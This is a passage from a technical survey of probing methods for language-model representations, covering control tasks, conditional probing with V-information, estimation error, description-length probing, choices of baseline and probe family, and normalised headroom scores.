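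*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses selectivity as a pass-or-fail criterion. It tests whether a probe with 1,024 hidden units can read the answers to simple tasks from a model's internal vectors, and counts a prediction as correct if the answer is among the probe's top ten. On naming an object's colour, the probe scored at least 0.82 in all six models, but the control probe scored as high or higher in each (0.882 compared with 0.824 in a Llama model), so the paper withdrew all six positive results. The control task prevented a false claim about a single representation, which is what Hewitt and Liang designed it to do.

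The most careful adaptation comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. They copied the model's internal vector from one position in the chain into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer came out right. A linear probe then predicted this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. Position therefore plays the part that the word type plays in part-of-speech probing, and they built two controls around it:

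- The origin control gives every vector at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for word types.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and every other link between vector and label disappears.

| Model | AUC, real labels | AUC, origin control | AUC, within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
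| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Averaged over 25 tasks, selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197 against the origin control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the within-position control. The within-position figure is more informative because the control probe can learn only what position predicts about the outcome. This makes the control similar to a baseline, but the probe must recover the position from the vector, whereas conditional probing would supply the position to both probes. Similarly, shuffling the real tags among the occurrences of each word type would preserve how often "record" is a noun, which would answer Pimentel and colleagues' complaint about ambiguity.

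### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How easily can this probe memorise labels for word types from this layer? | Control task |
| What does this layer add for the probe once it has the word? | Conditional probing |
| How much of the score depends on what the network learned in training? | The same network with random weights |
| How much does context reduce uncertainty about the property in the language itself? | Gain, with the best probes available |

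Conditional probing is better for comparing layers because it is least affected by differences in how easily a probe can identify the word. Control tasks are more useful beforehand, for choosing a probe. If two probe families do equally well on the real labels but one is much better at memorising random ones, its extra flexibility isn't useful, and the simpler family is easier to interpret. A researcher can then use the simpler family to compute the conditional score for every layer.

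The two methods can be combined by computing a conditional score on control labels. A control label depends only on the word type, which layer zero already determines, so an upper layer has no new information to add. It may still lower the loss, because a linear probe with more input dimensions can separate more word types. If it does, the same effect may also explain some of the layer's conditional score on the real labels. If the score on control labels is close to zero, easier memorisation is unlikely to explain what the layer adds on the real ones.

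## Estimation error and how to run the measurement

The definition of the conditional score assumes the best probes in V and an average over all text, but a researcher has only trained probes and a sample. The loss that a trained probe gets on held-out text has three parts:

measured loss = H_V(Y|R) + shortfall + sampling error

The shortfall is how much worse the trained probe would do than the best probe in V if both were tested on unlimited text, so it is never negative. It arises because the probe fits accidental patterns in its limited training data, or because optimisation stops before reaching the best weights. The sampling error arises because the held-out text is finite, and it can be positive or negative.

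Subtracting the joint probe's loss from the baseline probe's gives

measured score = I_V(φ→Y|B) + (baseline shortfall − joint shortfall) + difference in sampling errors

So each loss is too high on average, but the score, which is the difference between them, can be too high or too low. The joint probe has twice as many informative inputs and usually overfits more, which makes the score too low. An undertrained baseline probe makes the score too high.

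A textbook approximation gives a sense of scale: fitting k free weights to n examples adds about k/2n nats of overfitting. For sentiment, RoBERTa's φ adds 768 free weights, and SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so the extra loss would be about 0.006 nats, or 0.008 bits. (The approximation assumes independent examples and a probe trained to its minimum, so this is only a rough size.)

### Impossible values in the 2021 tables

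Giving a probe access to layer zero cannot raise V-entropy, so if the measured loss rises when Hewitt and colleagues add layer zero to another layer, the cause must be estimation error. The loss rises in two of the 60 comparisons on RoBERTa's contextual layers, from 0.545 to 0.549 bits for sentiment at layer 4 and from 0.168 to 0.171 for named entities at layer 8. On ELMo's first layer, the conditional score for sentiment is 0.17 and the baselined score is 0.18. The conditional score should be at least as high as the baselined score, so this is also an error, though the gap before rounding could be anything up to 0.02.

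Errors as large as those in the two cases out of 60 could affect any of the other 58 comparisons unnoticed, because an error is visible here only when it outweighs a real gain.

The probes that receive layer zero twice provide another check, since the second copy gives a linear probe nothing new and any change in loss therefore comes from training. The last column of the table shows how much conditioning shrinks the decline from layer 4 to layer 12 discussed earlier (layer 7 to layer 12 for sentiment). All figures are in bits.

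| Property | Loss, layer zero once | Loss, layer zero twice | Decline removed by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal tags | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0.037 |
| English tags | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.044 |
| Dependency labels | 1.468 | 1.466 | 0.030 |
| Named entities | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.003 |
| Sentiment | 0.643 | 0.639 | 0.009 |

The results for both sets of part-of-speech tags and for dependency labels are at least fifteen times larger than these discrepancies. The 0.003-bit result for named entities is no larger than the impossible value at layer 8, so it may well be noise. The ranking of layers 3 to 11 on universal tags may well be noise too, because their conditional scores all lie within 0.003 bits of one another.

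These comparisons probably understate the error. Both layer-zero probes score the same words, so much of the sampling error cancels, and a duplicate input adds no new chance patterns to overfit.

The sentiment estimates are the noisiest because SST-2's development set has only 872 sentences, while OntoNotes has well over 100,000 words. Adding layer zero raises accuracy at layer 12 from 84.3% to 84.7%, a net change of four sentences, but the standard error of a single accuracy near 85% is about 1.2 points. Hewitt and colleagues report one figure per probe, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from the tables whether differences this small are real.

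### A false gain from early stopping

Estimation error can also produce a large and consistent gain where none exists. Liang and colleagues tested the zero-padded comparison on image classifiers. They kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the labels, which record whether the classifier was correct, with random draws that depended only on the classifier's confidence. They therefore knew that routing could add no information about the labels.

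A probe with one hidden layer nevertheless showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 runs that used the classifier's confidence as the baseline, while linear probes showed none. The baseline and joint probes had the same architecture and input width, so the gain did not come from extra parameters.

Liang and colleagues traced the false gains to the software's early-stopping rule. It kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, although they scored the probes by log loss. A probe's probabilities can improve without changing its predicted labels, and therefore its accuracy, so the rule stopped the baseline probe too soon. On average, it kept the baseline probe from epoch 18 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), whereas selecting by validation log loss would have kept the one from epoch 56. The two criteria gave similar results for the joint probe, at epochs 37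 and 42. Stopping too soon left the baseline probe 0.0264 nats (0.038 bits) worse than the true probabilities, which made the joint probe appear better by comparison.

Selecting by log loss instead, on the same training runs, reduced the false gains from 50 in 120 to none. In a second implementation, they fell from 83 to none. With random noise in place of routing, the same change reduced them from 80 in 120 to none. The 2021 experiments avoided this particular problem because their probes were linear and their learning rate depended on validation loss.

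With 5,000 examples, the corrected comparison did not detect a real signal of about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) in any of 20 trials in either of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. This test reassigns the routing signals among examples in a way that preserves their estimated relation to the outputs, retrains the probe each time, and checks whether the probe does better with the real assignment than with most of the reassigned ones. A conditional score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a layer adds nothing, unless the researcher has shown that the same procedure can detect a small gain.

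### Generalisation bounds

Xu and colleagues prove that V-information estimated from enough data will be close to the true value. Their estimate uses the lowest average loss that any function in V reaches on a dataset of N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its error is at most

4ℜ_N + 2c√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The log-probabilities must lie between −c and c. The first term contains the Rademacher complexity, ℜ_N, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise. It is calculated by giving each example a random plus or minus sign and measuring how closely the log-probabilities of the best function in V can follow the signs. A family that can follow random signs can also fit chance patterns in a sample, so simpler families have tighter bounds. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

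The proof bounds the error in each of the two entropies and adds the bounds. The same steps work for H_V(Y|B) and H_V(Y|B,φ), so the formula also applies to the conditional score.

The bound is too loose to check the findings on RoBERTa. With a million independent examples, c = 5 nats and 95% confidence, the bound's second term alone is 0.027 nats (0.039 bits), slightly more than the 0.037 bits by which conditioning reduced the decline in universal tags.

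It also applies to the loss on the training examples, while probing papers report loss on held-out text. On average, the lowest training loss underestimates the V-entropy, because the probe has adapted to those examples, and the held-out loss overestimates it. If training reaches its minimum, the two losses therefore bracket the V-entropy on average, and a narrow gap between them indicates little overfitting.

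*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar bound to decide how much data a comparison needs. A researcher runs a small pilot, halves the difference between the two probes' scores, and solves for the training set size at which the bound equals that half. At that size, neither score can be far enough from its best value to reverse the order of the two probes.

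Their numerical example miscounts the possible classifiers. A linear probe with 4,097 stored weights, each of which can take 2³² values, is one of 2³² raised to the power 4,097 possible classifiers, but the example uses 2³² × 4,097. With 65,536 training examples, their count bounds the gap from the best accuracy at 0.039. The correct count gives a bound of about 1.7, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. However, the recommended sizes gave a better than 80% chance of detecting a real difference in their experiments, so the method may still work as a rule of thumb.

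### A procedure

The following steps deal with each source of error in turn.

1. **Split the text three ways.** Train on one part, make every choice about training on the second, and score once on the third. Garg does this and leaves negative scores as they are. Raising them to zero would make an average of pure noise positive.
2. **Match the inputs.** Use [B; φ] and [B; 0], and standardise B and φ separately. Do not compress the joined vector with a fixed method such as principal component analysis, because this can break optional ignorance and more data would not repair it.
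3. **Tune each probe separately.** The best learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point for 768 inputs may not suit 1,536. Choose all of them by validation log loss. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) lists convergence, a suitable training schedule, regularisation and a good probe family as conditions for a probe's loss to approximate a conditional entropy.
4. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the accuracy of probes on one Gemma model was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three seeds, though on another model all three seeds agreed exactly. Averaging over seeds is simpler than picking the best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) picks the best of 100 seeds by validation loss, and most of the uncertainty in its results comes from which 100 seeds it happened to draw.
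5. **Compute a paired confidence interval.** For each sentence, subtract the joint probe's loss from the baseline probe's, then resample whole sentences a few thousand times and recompute the score. Pairing removes variation in how hard the sentences are, and resampling sentences allows for the dependence between neighbouring words. The interval does not include variation from retraining, so report the spread over seeds as well.
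6. **Report accuracy beside log loss.** Accuracy shows how many labels the gain changes. Zhu and colleagues compare two probes with McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that exactly one of them gets right.
7. **Shuffle φ and train again.** After shuffling across the whole text, φ is independent of B and Y, so the true score is zero and any measured score is error. A second shuffle, among occurrences of the same word type, keeps whatever φ reveals about the word and removes only the link to context.

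Shuffling φ within word types is a simple form of the conditional permutation test. Liang and colleagues had to estimate how routing depends on the outputs, but no such estimate is needed when B is one fixed vector per word type, because φ can be replaced with its value from another occurrence of the same word. Words that occur only once cannot be shuffled.

Statisticians have a general theory of similar comparisons, called variable importance. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) defines the importance of a group of inputs as the predictive performance lost by using only functions that ignore the group. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) provides hypothesis tests for this quantity. That framework aims to measure a property of the data that does not depend on any particular prediction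 algorithm, whereas conditional V-information depends on V by design.

### Counting the cost of learning

Two layers can have the same conditional score even if a probe needs a thousand labelled words to learn from one and a million to learn from the other. Minimum description length probing accounts for this difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov) describes a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

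In their online code, the two parties train identical probes as the labels arrive. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both parties train a probe on that block, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the second block. They then train on both blocks to encode the third, and so on:

L(Y|R) = t₁ log₂K + total log loss on each later block, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks

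The first block in their experiments is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total amount sent. The total code is shorter when the probe learns from few examples. Their other method, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that must be precise.

For part of speech in ELMo, the online code length was 173 kilobits for layer 0, 96 for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2. Layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 for all five seeds tested, but their accuracy ranking depended on the seed. Layer 1 was more accurate with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

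To combine this method with conditioning, the researcher computes one code length from B and another from B and φ together, then subtracts:

L(Y|B) − L(Y|B,φ)

The first block has the same code length in both, so it cancels. This leaves the gain on each later block, and dividing the total gain by the number of labels in those blocks gives an average of conditional scores measured with more and more training data. The last block gets about half the weight, and the researcher scores it with probes trained on half the data.

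This difference can be negative even without estimation error, if φ helps too little to make up for the extra examples needed to learn its weights. The joint probe's greater need for data is a source of error when estimating conditional V-information, but with this difference it is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Which measure to use depends on whether the researcher wants to know what a probe could extract with ample data or how readily it can learn to do so.

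*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an online code on artificial data containing five known amounts of information, from 4 to 512 bits. The code ranked the amounts correctly, and its estimates were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values. It achieved this with the option of using the original model for any later block where that gave a shorter code. A conditional version could use the baseline probe in the same way, adding one bit per block to tell the receiver which probe to use.

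## Choosing the baseline and the probe family

Even with perfect training and unlimited text, a conditional score depends on the choice of baseline B and probe family V. The two choices interact because the subtraction removes only what probes in V can extract from B. If B contains information that those probes cannot extract, the score may include it as a contribution from φ.

### Three examples with fair bits

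Let b₁ and b₂ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The baseline is the pair (b₁, b₂), and the property Y is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The representation φ is the product b₁b₂, which is 1 only when both bits are 1.

A linear probe can't learn XOR from the two bits. A positive weight on b₁ helps with the pair (1, 0) but hurts just as much with (1, 1), so the probe can do no better than give each label probability 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. However,

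Y = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂

so a linear probe that also has φ can bring its loss as close to 0 as the researcher likes. The conditional score is a full bit, even though φ is computed from B alone and contains nothing that B lacks.

A one-hot vector can encode the same baseline, with one position for each of the four possible pairs. The position for the actual pair holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. This vector has the same Shannon information as the two bits, but a linear probe has a separate weight for each pair and can learn the right label for all four. The probe's loss on the baseline alone approaches 0, so φ adds nothing.

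In the last example, which appeared earlier in the discussion of independence, B and φ are independent fair bits and Y is their XOR. φ adds 1 bit for a non-linear probe but 0 for a linear probe, whose loss stays at 1 bit. One-hot coding of B would not help here, because a linear probe can only add a fixed contribution from φ, and the direction of φ's effect has to depend on B.

| Example | Probe | Loss from B | Loss from φ | Loss from both | Conditional score |
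|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = b₁ XOR b₂, φ = b₁b₂, B as two bits | Linear | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, B as a one-hot vector | Linear | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = B XOR φ | Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = B XOR φ | Non-linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A positive score therefore does not necessarily mean that φ contains anything from outside the baseline. The shuffling test described earlier, which shuffles φ among examples with the same B, distinguishes the two cases that score 1 bit. The score drops to zero if φ is an independent bit, but stays at 1 bit if φ is b₁b₂, because examples with the same B all have the same product and shuffling changes nothing.

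### Layer zero and one-hot word identity

Real word vectors raise the same problem. With a one-hot vector for each word type, a linear probe has separate weights for every type and, given enough text, can match how often each type takes each tag. RoBERTa's layer zero represents each word with 768 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 769 adjustable values per label and can set the scores of at most 769 word types independently. A large corpus has tens of thousands of types. The probe's scores for the rest depend on similar words having similar vectors. An upper layer that only made a word's usual tag easier to read would therefore get a positive score without using any context.

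Hewitt and colleagues always conditioned on layer zero, so their results don't show how much of RoBERTa's 0.226 bits for part of speech arises this way. The layer-zero probe was 90.8% accurate, while always choosing a word's most frequent tag is about 92% accurate on newspaper text. The figures come from different texts, but they suggest that a linear probe on layer zero may miss a little of what the word type alone can predict.

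One-hot vectors have a different weakness. They contain no usable information about words missing from the probe's training text. Layer zero can place such a word near similar ones, so an upper layer could get a positive score over a one-hot baseline just by preserving that similarity. Such effects can be large, since the choice between two word-type baselines changed the estimated gain for Turkish by 0.65 bits. A researcher can use layer zero and the one-hot vector together as the baseline, then use the shuffling test to check any gain that remains.

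A baseline need not come from the network, and Garg chooses it to suit the scientific question. A poor choice can make a small finding look large. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal vector at the end of a prompt predicts which ingredients the model will avoid in a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, which is 18.8 points better than always guessing the more common answer (65.0%) but only 6.4 points better than guessing each ingredient's usual answer (77.4%). The ingredient plays the same role here as the word type in part-of-speech probing.

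### Unique and synergistic information

The XOR of two independent bits is a standard example in the theory of how several sources jointly inform about a target. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the Shannon information that two sources provide into four parts. Each source may have unique information, both may have the same redundant information, and the combination may provide synergy, which neither source has alone. With B and φ as the sources,

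I(B;Y) = unique to B + redundant

I(φ;Y) = unique to φ + redundant

I(B,φ;Y) = unique to B + unique to φ + redundant + synergy

Subtracting the first line from the third gives the Shannon version of the conditional score, and subtracting the first from the second gives the baselined version:

conditional score = unique to φ + synergy

baselined score = unique to φ − unique to B

The redundant part cancels in both, and only the conditional score includes synergy. When Y is B XOR φ, the full bit is synergy.

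The three-word language from earlier is a less obvious case. Its representation is a flag that is 1 only when "record" is a verb. To calculate redundancy, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources provide about each possible label, then average over the labels. By this measure, the flag's 0.11 bits of information are all redundant with the word type. The flag therefore has no unique information, and its conditional score of 0.27 bits is entirely synergy. The word type has 0.60 bits of unique information, which is why the baselined score is −0.60.

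This division depends on the measure of redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. An early criticism of Williams and Beer's measure was that it counts one bit of information as redundant when the target is a copy of two independent bits, even though the two bits share no information. Liardi and colleagues also report that some properties researchers want from a redundancy measure are mutually incompatible.

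The dispute does not affect the sum of unique information and synergy, because that sum is the conditional mutual information, which has the same value however one divides it. A researcher can therefore report a conditional score without taking sides, but should not describe it as information that φ contains by itself. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) calls this sum the information one obtains only with access to the source.

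The division into unique information and synergy with B applies only to Shannon information. When φ is b₁b₂, both terms are zero, but its conditional score with a linear probe is 1 bit.

### The dispute over probe families

Advocates of simple probes want to be sure that the network, not the probe, has done most of the computation needed to predict a property. Barez and colleagues explain that when only a highly non-linear probe succeeds, the network may encode the property in a complex form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. They advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to validate a result cautiously if a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds.

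By contrast, Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, for the reasons given earlier. Others argue that researchers should not expect information to be linearly readable in a network's intermediate layers, because training rarely favors that form there.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that always preferring the most accurate probe or always preferring the simplest one leads to absurd results. The most accurate probe shows what can be inferred from the sentence but little about the representation. With the simplest probes, one-hot and even random word vectors do better than BERT's on part of speech and dependency labels, because these probes can use little beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot vector encodes directly. Conditioning on a one-hot vector would partly fix this, since the best simple probe given both the one-hot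 vector and the representation can never do worse than the best one given the one-hot vector alone.

They propose training probes of many sizes and plotting accuracy against complexity. They measure complexity by the size or rank of the weight matrix, or by how well the probe memorises shuffled labels. For each representation, they keep the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. They also recommend probing for harder properties, such as full dependency parsing, which requires the whole tree of grammatical relations in a sentence. Contextual vectors did much better than non-contextual ones on this task.

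Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct family. A linear V is the hypothesis that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to predict the property. Hewitt and Manning had earlier proposed that distances in a sentence's syntax tree match squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation, and later researchers tested other geometries. Under this view, success with a small, simple family is more interesting because it reveals a simpler relationship.

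This approach makes clear what a result means, but not which hypothesis to test. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a shortlist of probe families from a mathematical requirement. They prove that, under standard technical conditions, if two models with linear output layers give identical outputs, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible affine transformation. A probe family should therefore give the same results after any such change of coordinates. If its score functions must also be continuous and form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only non-trivial options are families consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

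Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of inputs, which are the terms required in the bit examples. With a degree-2 family, the score of φ = b₁b₂ falls from 1 bit to 0, and the score when Y is B XOR φ rises from 0 to 1 bit.

A full degree-2 probe on two joined RoBERTa vectors would have about 1.2 million coefficients per label. Lee and Kondor instead add the product of two linear functions to an ordinary linear probe. On a task that required comparing tokens, this restricted probe raised AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over linear probes in models from the Pythia family. So a linear probe can miss a lot when a property depends on a combination of inputs. The argument is limited because the theorem about identical outputs concerns the final layer, and because the family of probes with a hidden layer of fixed width also stays the same under a change of coordinates, although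 it does not form a linear space.

The choice of probe family often makes little difference. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. Conditional scores need more care because they can rise or fall as the probe family V grows. A conditional score from a linear probe is therefore not a lower bound on the score from a larger family, as the product b₁b₂ shows. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt describes each successful extraction as proof of a lower bound on what a network encodes, which is right for information read from a single representation but not for conditional scores.

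Reporting conditional scores for both a linear and a modestly non-linear family is therefore useful. If the gain disappears with the larger family and overfitting is not the cause, φ was probably making information in B easier to read. If a gain appears only with the larger family, φ may encode something non-linearly or be useful only in combination with B.

### Supplying the baseline or removing it

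A researcher could also remove the baseline from φ and probe what is left, instead of supplying the baseline to both probes. The usual method is to predict each number in φ from B by linear regression and keep the residual, the part that the regression cannot predict. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a related method of concept erasure, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen concept while changing the vector as little as possible. When the concept's true label is known for every vector, a variant of the method gives the regression residual plus a constant. If the concept is a one-hot word identity, the residual is each vector minus the average vector of its word type.

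For a numerical property and linear probes, removing the baseline by regression gives the same gain in R² as supplying it to the probe. The residual is uncorrelated with B, so its contribution to R² adds to B's. The two methods can give different results for categorical properties or non-linear probes. The last column of the table gives the information in the residual alone, and all values are in bits.

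| Example | B supplied, linear probe | B supplied, non-linear probe | B removed, either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = b₁ XOR b₂, φ = b₁b₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = B XOR φ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-word language | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

When φ is b₁b₂, the residual is ¼ if the bits match and −¼ if they differ, so it determines Y. A non-linear probe given B would not need φ, but φ still carries a full bit about Y after removal. When Y is B XOR φ, regression removes nothing from φ, and φ alone does not predict Y, so removal misses the information about Y that B and φ provide only together.

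In the three-word language, regression subtracts the flag's average for each word type, which is 0 for "table" and "sleep" and ¼ for "record". The residual is therefore −¼ for "record" as a noun, ¾ for "record" as a verb and 0 for everything else. The original flag had the same value for the noun "record" as for "table" and "sleep", but the residual has a different value. Subtracting the averages therefore makes the word easier to identify and raises the information about Y from 0.11 to 0.31 bits.

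The same effect occurs in real data. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested the use of regression to remove confounds, unwanted variables related to both the inputs and the target. As an extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound, so proper removal should have made prediction worse. On bank customer data, a decision tree's AUC instead rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the inputs, which destroys any real information, the AUC was 0.48 without removal and 0.99 with it. The regression had left tiny differences between the groups that the tree could use. Logistic regression, a linear method, predicted worse after removal, as it should have.

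*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear predictors may still recover a concept after linear erasure. Removing the baseline this way is therefore especially risky with a non-linear probe.

Neuroscientists faced this choice earlier, when predicting people's characteristics or mental states from brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the scans of 217 people while trying to exclude the influence of overall brain size. They decided against adding brain size to the inputs because a single performance score cannot separate its contribution from that of the scan data. Conditional probing avoids this problem by subtracting the score of the baseline alone.

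Snoek and colleagues also found problems with the other common methods. Choosing a subset of people in which gender and brain size were uncorrelated made predictions look too accurate, because the selection tended to discard people who were hard to classify. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it made them look too inaccurate, sometimes significantly worse than chance. Fitting the regression separately within each round of cross-validation gave plausible results. A researcher who removes a word baseline from φ should likewise fit the regression on the training text only.

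Another option is to test only ambiguous words, such as "record". In the three-word language, this gives a conditional score of 0.81 bits per occurrence of "record", which is the same gain as 0.27 bits per word averaged over all words. The result is easy to interpret and focuses on the words for which context matters.

The selection must not depend on whether the baseline probe gets an occurrence wrong, however, because keeping only its errors would make any representation look more useful. Rare words are also hard to classify, since a word that appears once in the labelled text looks unambiguous even if it isn't. For properties such as dependency labels, most words are ambiguous, so the restriction would exclude few of them. Supplying the baseline to the probe avoids these problems and keeps the full dataset.

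### Readable and used information

Even with a well-chosen baseline and probe family, probing shows only that a probe can read a property, which the network may never use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which probes found features that a model did not need for its task. This is a serious objection to relying on probes to explain how a model reached a particular answer.

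Hewitt accepts that knowing what a network uses is important, but replies that people often adapt networks to new tasks or reuse their internal vectors in other systems, and may never look at the original network's predictions. For them, it matters what information is easy to extract, whether or not the original network used it. He argues that a system knows what it makes easier to predict, and allows that by this standard a book has knowledge too.

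Some recent evidence supports his point that current performance can fail to show what further training could bring out. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo language model (saved copies from different stages of its training) on arithmetic problems. Both began at 3.5% accuracy, but after the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, one checkpoint's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%. The researchers use V-information to explain how training can make existing information more usable, but they did not measure it in these checkpoints, so the link to probing remains a hypothesis.

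A model may also have access to information that a probe can't read. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the model's own statement about which ingredients it would avoid was 87.8% accurate, four points better than the best probe. A low conditional score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Even when the score is high, the model may not use the information.

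Causal tests directly examine whether a model uses information by changing its internal vectors and observing the output. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes work by Tigges and colleagues, who found a single direction in a language model's vectors that controlled whether its output had positive or negative sentiment. A probe alone could not have established this, since it only measures a correlation between vectors and labels. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have also used directions found by linear probes to steer models, so probing can help researchers choose what to change.

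Such an intervention would also need a baseline to test what conditional probing measures. Erasing all part-of-speech information from RoBERTa's fourth layer would remove both what comes from context and what follows from the word's identity. If the model's predictions then got worse, either loss could be responsible. A more specific test would erase only the part-of-speech differences between occurrences of the same word type, such as "record" as a noun and as a verb. If this changed the model's predictions and erasing a random direction of similar size did not, that would be good evidence that the model uses the information that layer zero cannot supply.

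## Text baselines and ceilings in recent work

Layer zero is a natural baseline for part of speech, which depends mostly on the word itself, but it suits some other properties less well. If a probe predicts a town's longitude from a language model's vector for its name, much of the answer may come from the spelling, and no layer contains only the spelling. Garg therefore lets the researcher choose any simple input as the baseline. Garg also adds a second reference point, which is how well the full input can predict the property. A gain of 0.2 over the baseline is impressive if the largest possible gain is 0.25, but much less so if it is 0.8.

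### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the R² of the best possible predictor that has only the baseline B. The ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that has the full input X, and the headroom is the difference:

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|B)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(Y|B) is the variance of the property among inputs with the same baseline. The baseline must be part of the input or a function of it, so the headroom is never negative. Garg expresses a probe's score as a share of the headroom, in two versions:

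U_H = [R²(φ) − floor] / headroom

U_{H|O} = [R²(B,φ) − floor] / headroom

Garg writes H for the representation and O for the baseline. The numerators are the baselined and conditional scores in R² form. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9. If a probe reaches 0.6 from φ alone and 0.8 from B and φ together, U_H is 0.25 and U_{H|O} is 0.75.

With the best possible predictors and unlimited data, U_H ≤ U_{H|O} ≤ 1 whenever there is any headroom:

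1. A predictor that has both B and φ can ignore B, so R²(B,φ) ≥ R²(φ). Subtracting the floor from both sides and dividing by the headroom gives U_{H|O} ≥ U_H.
2. B and φ are both functions of X, so a predictor that has X can compute them. R²(B,φ) therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, which gives U_{H|O} ≤ 1.

The two scores differ by [R²(B,φ) − R²(φ)] / headroom, which is the gain from adding the baseline to the representation, as a share of the headroom. U_H can therefore understate what a layer adds but cannot overstate it.

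Both steps also work for a restricted probe family, as long as the family satisfies optional ignorance and the ceiling is still that of the best possible predictor. Outside simulations, however, Garg has to estimate the ceiling by training ordinary regressions on the full input. This tends to underestimate the ceiling, which inflates the normalised scores and can push them above 1.

The restriction on the probes also makes the scores informative. With unlimited probes, U_H would be 1 for every network that preserves its input, just as Pimentel and colleagues' gain would be the same for all of them. In practice, U_H compares what an ordinary probe can read from the vector with what an ideal predictor could get from the input.

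Headroom can be small for two reasons. Suppose the property depends on the baseline and on a hidden quantity Z that the network has to infer from the rest of the input. If the property barely depends on Z, the floor rises towards the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If the input reveals little about Z, the ceiling falls towards the floor, which is weak identification. If the property is part of speech, for example, a text with few ambiguous words would raise the floor, and a text cut into fragments too short to show whether "record" is a noun would lower the ceiling. In either case, a probe would gain little over the baseline, however good the network was.

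Garg proves a bound for each case. The proofs start from the fact that the headroom times Var(Y) equals the average squared change in the best prediction of Y when the predictor receives the full input as well as B. It follows that

headroom ≤ E[L(B)² Var(Z|B)] / Var(Y)

headroom ≤ M² I(X;Z|B) / (2 Var(Y))

L(B) limits how fast the property can change with Z for a given baseline, M is the most Z can change the property, and I(X;Z|B) is Shannon's conditional mutual information in nats. The first bound is small when sensitivity is weak, and the second is small when identification is weak.

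### The meta-analysis test

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect into one estimate. Garg trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses of 32 studies each. For each study, the model receives the reported effect and the logarithm of its sampling variance σᵢ², the uncertainty due to a limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the model never receives. To estimate the overall effect well, the model should weight each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so it has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

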